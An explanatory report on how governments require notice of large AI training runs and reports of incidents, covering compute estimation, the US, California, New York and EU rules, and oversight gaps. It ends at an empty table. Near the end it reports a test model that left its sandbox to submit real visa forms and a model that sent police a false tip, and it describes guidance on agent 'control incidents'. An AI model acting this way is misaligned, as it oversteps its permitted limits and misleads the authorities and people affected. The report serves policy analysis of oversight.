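# Reporting and monitoring of large AI training runs

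## What a large training run is and who can see one

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model or substantially extends one. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Since 2023, governments have begun to require reports of runs this large. They reason that a model's abilities, and the harm it could do, tend to grow with the computation used to train it, and that early notice gives authorities time to examine the model before it reaches the public.

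The developer, the company or other body that trains the model, is the obvious party to ask about a large training run. But a run this large is hard to keep secret. A cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power in its data centres) may own the machines, a chip maker sold the chips in them, a power company supplies the electricity, and many employees know about the work. Lawmakers could require any of these parties to report what they know, or simply accept information they volunteer. Lawmakers could also learn from companies that make DNA to order, which already screen orders for dangerous sequences, and from regulators in many fields, who depend on tips from citizens and insiders.

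### What happens in a run

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern called the architecture. Training software feeds data through the model. For a language model, the data is mostly text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). After each batch, the software compares the model's predictions of the next token with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens, in a phase called pre-training.

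In post-training, the next phase, the developer adjusts the model using chosen examples, human ratings or tasks that a program can grade. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, although post-training as a whole could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Developers have since used far more compute for post-training, especially for models that reason at length before answering, so it is now less clear where "the run" ends.

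Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. It leaves the parameters fixed and consists of many small, separate jobs that rise and fall with demand, whereas pre-training is one large job in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Both often use the same hardware, so a busy data centre is weak evidence of a training run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI models and hardware, notes that developers may use the same data centres to experiment on, train and deploy models. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024 research and development had the larger share, but most of that went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs.

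The chips are processors built to do many multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading ones. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, and each chip uses about a kilowatt at full load, as much as a small microwave oven.

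### Two ways to count the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two methods of estimating the total for a model. The architecture-based method counts the arithmetic that the model requires:

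training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two operations. Tracing the error back through the model to work out the corrections takes about twice as much again, which is four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token, and then only the active ones count.)

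The hardware-based method counts what the machines delivered:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

The last term is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A well-run large job reaches perhaps 40% of peak performance.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, delivers 4 × 10^14 per second at 40% of peak. At that rate, the run needs 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 25 million chip-hours. On 20,000 chips, that is 1,250 hours, or about 52 days.

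Real models have taken a similar amount of computation to train. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, with less confidence, 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Inference needs only the two operations per parameter per token, so our example model would have to process about 45 trillion tokens for its users to use as much computation as its training did.

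The developer knows the parameters and tokens used in one formula, and the data centre operator knows the chips and hours used in the other, so an inspector with both sets of figures can check one estimate against the other. The hardware estimate is weakest in two of its inputs, the share of peak speed the chips reach and the number format. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, so an inspector who assumes 16-bit numbers when the run used 8-bit ones will get about half the true figure. The Commission accepts either method within a 30% margin of error, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

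Outsiders with neither set of figures estimate compute much less accurately. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also lists 22 models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot be sure. A regulator enforcing a legal threshold at that level would face the same doubt unless the developer reported its compute.

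### How large the leading runs are, and who can do them

By Epoch AI's count, the largest known run produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly fourteen times as much as the worked example. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The largest known training run may not be the largest there has been. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the institute's publications, puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the Chinese site 81,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s that would match its speed), so Colossus 2 should have somewhat over a million. Running at 40% of its 8-bit peak for 90 days, a site of that size could perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. SpaceX may not have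 given the whole site to a single run, but the hardware exists for runs ten times larger than Grok 4's, and the public record would not necessarily include them.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) lead in computing power. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. More developers than these five can train a model at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above that level, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models from twelve developers, including Mistral in France, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

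Nobody knows how many organisations could repeat the worked example today, but the number must be well above twelve. The example's 20,000 chips are a thousandth of those shipped by late 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at that time. So a regulator can easily contact the handful of firms covered by a rule aimed at the very largest runs, but a rule set at 10^25 would also cover developers the regulator has never heard of.

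### Who sees what, and when

| Observer | What comes into view | At what stage |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything: planned size, data, chips, test results | From months before the run |
| Employees | Whatever their work touches, including what the company leaves out of its reports | Before, during and after |
| Cloud provider | The customer, the chips and hours it uses, the general type of job | From the contract onwards |
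| Chip maker | The buyer, the type and number of chips | At the sale, before any run |
| Power company | The place and size of the electrical load | From the request for a connection onwards |
| Neighbours and local officials | Permit applications, building work, generators, noise | From the permit application onwards |
| Satellite analysts | Buildings, cooling units, generators, substations | From the clearing of the land onwards |

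After the developer and its staff, the cloud provider can see the most about a training run. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers already hold enough billing and technical data to work out whether a workload (any computing job) is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it has used, without reading the customer's code or data. They considered this likely to be feasible, though the classification methods still needed development at the time. The provider would not see what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

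The provider's view is only useful if the provider and the developer are different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own their hardware, so the people who could observe a training run work for the same company as the people running it.

Chip makers know where their chips went, but that doesn't tell them how the chips were used. No single maker sees the whole market, either. Nvidia had about half of all units sold by late 2025, and Google makes chips largely for its own data centres. *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Chinese delivery company Meituan had built a model of 1.6 trillion parameters without Nvidia hardware. Resale and smuggling also make chip makers' records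 less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and even the low figure is many times the number required in the worked example.

People further removed from a training run can see only the buildings and signs of how much electricity they use. Large AI data centres give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where analysts can count the fans in satellite images and estimate the power used inside. Their diesel generators normally need air-quality permits, which local governments often publish. Epoch AI combines these sources. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Estimates can be wrong when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooling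 unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The institute estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Company announcements are not a reliable substitute for the database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis with the companies' announcements, and finds that the images and announcements did not always agree.

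Outsiders might not have noticed our 52-day run. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for servers and cooling, 20,000 chips need 40 to 50 megawatts, and the institute warns that it may miss data centres below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips and have no obvious cooling fans outside. Very large runs can be hard to see in full because they may spread over several regions, so that no single power company or town sees all of one. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters that have outgrown single data centres.

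Analysts cannot infer how a data center is used from its capacity. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site at the time could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. From above, twenty such runs look the same as a month of answering chatbot questions. Analysts often cannot tell which company is using the building.

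### Seven choices in any reporting scheme

Anyone designing a scheme for reporting training runs has to settle seven questions, all of which also arise in schemes unrelated to AI.

1. What triggers a report. Laws on AI mostly use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty applies, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A purchase of chips, the capacity of a data centre, a suspicious customer or an accident could serve instead.

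2. Who reports. The developer knows most and also has most to lose from candour. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn that self-reports may not be reliable as the incentives to obscure results grow. A cloud provider has less to hide, but it may be informing on its best customer.

3. What the report contains. It can be a bare notice that a run exists, or it can extend to the compute estimate, the protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of safety tests.

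4. When it is due. Developers can estimate training compute before the first chip starts work, so notice in advance is possible. The timing has to fit the length of runs: if the law allowed 60 days from the start, notice of the worked example could arrive after training had ended. An incident report, which someone makes after something has gone wrong, is a different instrument from notice of a run.

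5. Who receives it. The candidates include a regulator, a security agency, an independent auditor, another government and the public. The choice affects how much a company will put in writing, since reports can contain trade secrets.

6. How someone checks it. Verification means checking by a person other than the reporter that a report is true and complete, and those are two jobs. Chip-hours from the data centre can test the truth of a declared run, one that has been reported to whoever is entitled to know of it. Completeness means looking for undeclared runs, in places from which no report has come.

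7. What follows from it. The report may go into a file, or it may lead to further tests, conditions on release or an order to stop, with penalties for those who stay silent. Heim and Koessler would let a compute threshold open the regulator's inquiry and leave the choice of safety measures to closer examination of the model.

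## The United States: from notice of training runs to reports of incidents

From January 2024 to January 2025, the United States government required companies to report their largest training runs, including planned ones. The requirement rested on an executive order, which Donald Trump revoked on the day he returned to office. Officials now mostly ask developers to report incidents instead. California has since passed a law requiring developers to report serious incidents, New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, and in October 2026 the White House told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately.

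### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of such tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception.

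Companies had to describe their current and planned training and the physical and digital security around it. They had to report who held the model's weights (its parameters) and what protected them from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself.

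The order used compute to decide who had to report, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The worked example in the previous section, at 3.6 × 10^25, would have needed nearly three times as much computation to qualify. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. These models are usually far smaller than language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. A hundred H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak would reach 10^23 operations in 29 days.

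Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. The order required the department to draft rules for cloud companies with foreign customers.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. Under the Act, the president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and may use these powers to study what the country's industry can produce. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. These powers are all for gathering information, and nothing in section 4.2 let the government approve, delay or stop a training run.

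### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries, published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024 that would have made reporting routine (Federal Register, 2024). A company would email BIS each quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July and October, if it was conducting a run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to clarify anything still unclear.

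After its first notice, a company with nothing to declare would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. A company with something to hide would therefore have had to send the government a false statement, whereas under most reporting rules it could simply stay silent.

The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese or French developer training a model in its own country would not have had to report. Universities and research centres counted as companies. "Training" included fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, as in the formula given earlier (6 × parameters × training tokens).

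Under the proposed rule, owners of clusters would have reported on the same dates if their cluster had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training and its machines were joined by links faster than 300 Gbit/s. The executive order had set the link threshold at 100 Gbit/s and covered only machines in a single data centre. The proposed rule dropped the single-data-centre condition, which was sensible because developers now spread their largest clusters over several buildings.

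The two thresholds fit together. A cluster at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach the threshold for a training run in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days at peak speed

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days at 40% of peak

The rule would therefore have given BIS a list of every American cluster able to complete a reportable run in about a month, but the list would have omitted slower clusters that could complete one over a longer period. The 20,000 chips in the worked example have a combined peak of 2 × 10^19, a fifth of the threshold, and could still perform 10^26 operations in 145 days. The developer would have had to report that run, but BIS would have had no cluster report to check it against. The rule also did not specify a number format, so the cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100-class chips if operations are counted in 16-bit arithmetic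 and about half that if they are counted in 8-bit.

Quarterly deadlines work poorly for runs this short. Suppose a company sends its notice on 15 April and starts a 29-day run the next day. If BIS sends its questions at once, the answers are due on 15 May, the day the run ends. If the company instead decides on the run after its April notice and trains from 1 May to 30 May, its first notice of the run is due on 15 July, more than six weeks after training ends. The detailed answers then arrive in mid-August.

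Companies plan their largest runs many months ahead, so the six-month forecast would probably have included most of them in 2024. Forecasts would miss more runs as hardware gets faster. At the rate estimated earlier for SpaceX's Colossus 2, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 31 hours. A developer could complete dozens of them between quarterly notices, and some would surely be experiments that nobody had thought of in the previous quarter.

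### What the government received, and what critics said

Without waiting for the rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the duty was taking effect. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told him that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release to the public. The companies had agreed on categories of safety tests, but there was not yet a common standard for running them, so BIS could not easily have compared the companies' results.

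The companies' answers are still secret. The Defense Production Act forbids the government from publishing them unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence. In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and it noted that all or virtually all models in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The survey therefore probably gathered mostly plans, security arrangements and details of clusters, with few if any test results from models above the threshold. Because BIS chose the recipients, the survey could reach only developers it already knew about, whereas the proposed rule would have required companies to come forward themselves.

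The legal objection was to the order's use of a defence statute. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours light regulation, pointed out that concerns about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses had driven the order, while its testing and reporting requirements relied on a Cold War law meant to ensure the nation's defence. If a president can use that law to demand information about chatbots, he could probably use it to demand information from almost any industry.

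BIS said in the preamble to the proposed rule that makers of aircraft, tanks, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI models. It argued that the government therefore had to know how many American companies could build the most capable models, whether those models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS added that the government had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons. This argument seems strong enough to support the questions BIS planned to ask, since the Act largely lets the president decide what information is needed and expressly allows studies of industry. It would be a much weaker basis for rules on discrimination, which the reporting duty didn't cover. No court ruled on the matter before the order lapsed.

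Other critics, including Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds. Training compute is a flawed measure of capability. Good post-training can make up for a large shortfall in it, so a model below 10^26 operations may be more capable than one above. Under the proposed rule, though, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would only have had to answer a set of questions. BIS estimated that this would take all respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that comes to about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious error, and the rule's only remedy was that the department could change the threshold later.

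BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A government file listing the location of every large cluster and the defences around every leading model would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

BIS never issued a final rule, so it never formally answered its critics. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 20 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's order along with many others. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, but it ended the instruction to use the Act in this way, and with it both the advance notice of training runs and the planned national list of large clusters. A later president can end any duty created by executive order in the same way.

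### California, New York and Illinois

The states have acted by statute, which is harder to undo. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. Under the act, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it crosses the same 10^26 threshold, counting later fine-tuning and other modifications. It must then publish information about each new model on release and report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services, but it does not have to tell the state about the training run.

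Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these larger developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the penalty clause names only these larger developers. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

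The internal-use summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to the old advance notice. A developer may use a powerful model inside the company for months before releasing it, and the state can learn about risks during that time from the summaries. But the summaries depend on the developer having made an assessment, and they come after the model exists.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The version she announced gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred. This is a fifth of the time California allows, but both periods begin only when the company knows about the incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the companies.

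Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi (2026) and twelve co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere. Their report is a guide to carrying out SB 53, which they describe as an answer to an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act early may entrench policies that do not work, but those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the companies' claims. They call the law a critical first step, and they think California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Their view is well informed but not wholly detached, since one of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

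Their concern about incident reports looks justified, because California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a developer's best model were stolen, the clause on theft would not require it to report the incident to California until someone had been hurt.

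These state laws may not last in their present form. In a December 2025 executive order, the White House (2025) told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard would override conflicting state laws.

### Federal measures in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. The government gets 30 days to examine a model before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The period was 90 days in an earlier outline, according to Defense One (2026), and officials dropped a previous version two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. The final text forbids federal agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance on AI products.

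The order directed agencies to develop a classified set of tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", based on what it can do in cyberspace rather than the compute used to train it. That is a better measure of danger than a count of operations, at least for hacking, but the tests require a trained model. The Congressional Research Service warned of further gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

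In early August, a White House meeting between officials and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia produced a voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the text private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. Companies without access to the framework could hardly follow it. In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president on 9 September to publish the text.

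On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. Mascellino (2026) described it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

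Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force the following Sunday, 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and had its first case within the week.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder in July. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October.

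In a statement the next day, the Force's leaders responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They said they would not tolerate delayed notification. On 15 October the Force adopted its charter and put Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

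A day later NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. The definition includes events that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. Under the guidance, companies should also share near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The guidance also recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

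The visa applications look like a control incident in this sense. They probably would not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and no published account describes the model deceiving Anthropic. If so, California's law would not have required a report of the case that moved the White House to act.

### Whether the October demand is binding

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, accepted the officials' account and wrote that the administration was "now mandating" reports after an approach that had been voluntary at least in name. They printed the Force's statement in full, including the sentence "This notification and remediation process is not optional." Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.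 Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, described a task force with "no new rules" and cited a White House account that participants in the first meeting had discussed no new laws or regulations.

Stan's account is right about the law. The statement names no statute or regulation under which companies must report, whereas Biden's order named the Defense Production Act. The statement also does not define an incident or set a deadline in hours or days. It does not specify how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be, as Curi and colleagues themselves noted. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, but the September accord and the guidance that followed are both voluntary. Trump himself has called the accord "morally binding", and only six of the companies signed it, though the Force addressed its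 demand to all of them.

So a company that did not report an incident would not break any federal reporting rule that the Force has identified, but it would still be taking a serious risk. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which shows that the administration will act against a single company without a general rule. State laws also set deadlines for reporting the incidents they cover.

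The demand could become law. The June order rules out licences and preclearance, but a duty to report is neither. The Force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after its first meeting, to decide how the government should handle the technology, and Michael's reporting system could become the basis of a regulation. Until then, calling it a mandate is inaccurate, because the government has only announced the power to require reports.

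### What notice and incident reports can each tell an authority

If the 2024 rule had been in force when Anthropic trained the model that filed the visa forms, and if the run was large enough, BIS would have known in advance about the run, who would hold the weights and how Anthropic meant to protect them. It could also have asked about the company's tests. But BIS could not have predicted from the answers that a model would look for a live government website when a practice page failed to load, which Anthropic did not expect either.

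The incident report contained this kind of information, describing the task, the failure that started the trouble and the boundary that the model crossed. A single report may describe a freak event, but Hoefer argues that a collection of them can show which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures. He also wants near-misses included, because they can reveal what keeps coming close to failing, while an accident shows only what failed once. This seems right, since an engineer trying to prevent the next incident would learn more from twenty honest incident reports than from as many notices of training runs.

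But an incident report can only contain what the company has noticed. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic found out in late September. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that part. After the discovery, at least eight days passed before the State Department heard about the visa applications. A deadline like New York's would have helped there if it had covered the incident.

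Incident reports also come too late for some harms. If a foreign government copies a model's weights, the authorities can learn from a report what was taken, but they cannot get it back. If officials ask about security before the training run starts, the developer can still improve it. Advance notice is also useful if a model turns out to be able to help with a biological weapon, because officials have a chance to find qualified testers and arrange access before the developer starts using the model, although Biden's order gave them no power to insist on changes.

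Review before release does not fill this gap. The visa applications and the false tip came from models that Anthropic was still testing, so a model can cause harm outside the company before it is released. Under the current federal scheme, the government may not know during testing that the model exists.

Notice of training runs also helps authorities interpret a lack of incident reports. Suppose they receive ten reports from one company in a year and none from another. The second company may be safer, it may be bad at detecting trouble, it may be hiding something, or it may not have trained anything large. A list of training runs would at least settle the last possibility. It would also let investigators calculate incidents per run, since ten incidents in two runs is a much higher rate than ten in two hundred. The quarterly notices of 2024 would have provided such a list for American developers,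 with a few hundred hours of work per company, but the incident reports of 2026 come without one.

Companies have more reason to be guarded in an incident report than in a notice of a training run. A notice contains little that could embarrass a company, and the Defense Production Act required the government to keep it confidential. An honest incident report may set out what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer observes that it would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The Force further discouraged candour when it responded to Anthropic's voluntary report by telling the company to be fully transparent with the public at once and warning others that it would not tolerate delay or inadequate corrective action. A company that saw this reaction might be a little less eager to investigate its own logs, since it would have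 nothing to report if it found nothing. Hoefer cites work by GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, that recommends including near-misses and finding ways to encourage early and frank reports. Some protection for companies that report promptly would be an obvious first step.

A developer can use its existing models to design experiments, write training code and improve the next model without any single run crossing a threshold and without any accident, so neither notices of training runs nor incident reports would cover this work. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Ziosi and her co-authors likewise list the full automation of AI research among the challenges that California still has to meet. The proposed disclosures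 would show the government how fast a developer's abilities might grow, which neither a compute figure nor a list of accidents can show. They would be harder to check than a compute figure, which can be compared with the chips and hours in a data centre, because there is no agreed unit for the share of research that a model has done.

American authorities would learn more about how advanced AI fails from incident reports than from notice of training runs, but they can use both. Notice takes little effort to give, reveals little that a company needs to hide from its own government, and helps officials identify which companies should be sending incident reports. BIS had barely begun to collect notices when the requirement was dropped in 2025, so the case for dropping it was not that it had failed.

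## The European Union's duty to notify the Commission

The European Union still requires the kind of notice that the United States stopped requiring in January 2025. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of any general-purpose model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the former American threshold. The notice is often due before training begins. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore it.

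### The presumption and the notice

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

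Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model crosses the threshold, or after "it becomes known" that it will. The second condition gives the Commission advance notice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret it strictly. Because companies allocate chips well ahead, the guidelines say they should estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. If it is below, they must keep monitoring their usage in case the total turns out higher. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

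The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer calculated it. Unlike the American reports, it does not cover security or test results, which the Act deals with separately.

Some large runs fall outside the duty. A general-purpose model must be competent at a wide range of tasks, so the guidelines exclude models that only play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech, however much compute they use. A model trained only on DNA would probably be outside as well, although Biden's order had a special, lower threshold for such models. The duty also applies only to developers who place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Chinese company selling in Europe is therefore covered, though it would not have been under the American rule. But a company that trained a model purely for use in its own laboratories in California would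 probably not have to notify the Commission.

### What counts towards the total

The Act counts "cumulative" compute, which under the guidelines means all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training and fine-tuning. If the developer starts from an existing model's weights, the compute that produced those weights counts too. So does the compute used to generate synthetic training data (text written by another model), unless the data is publicly available. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

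When counting operations, developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models that only score the main model's answers. They may also leave out the training of the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. All operations count equally, whatever the number format, a point the proposed American rule left open.

### One run, from plan to notice

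Imagine a company in Lyon that plans to carry out the run from the worked example, with 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and 20,000 chips. Some of its training data is synthetic. To get it, a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, of which the company keeps one trillion. Its estimate looks like this:

pre-training: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

synthetic data: 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 0.2 × 10^25

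planned post-training: 0.7 × 10^25

total to report: 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
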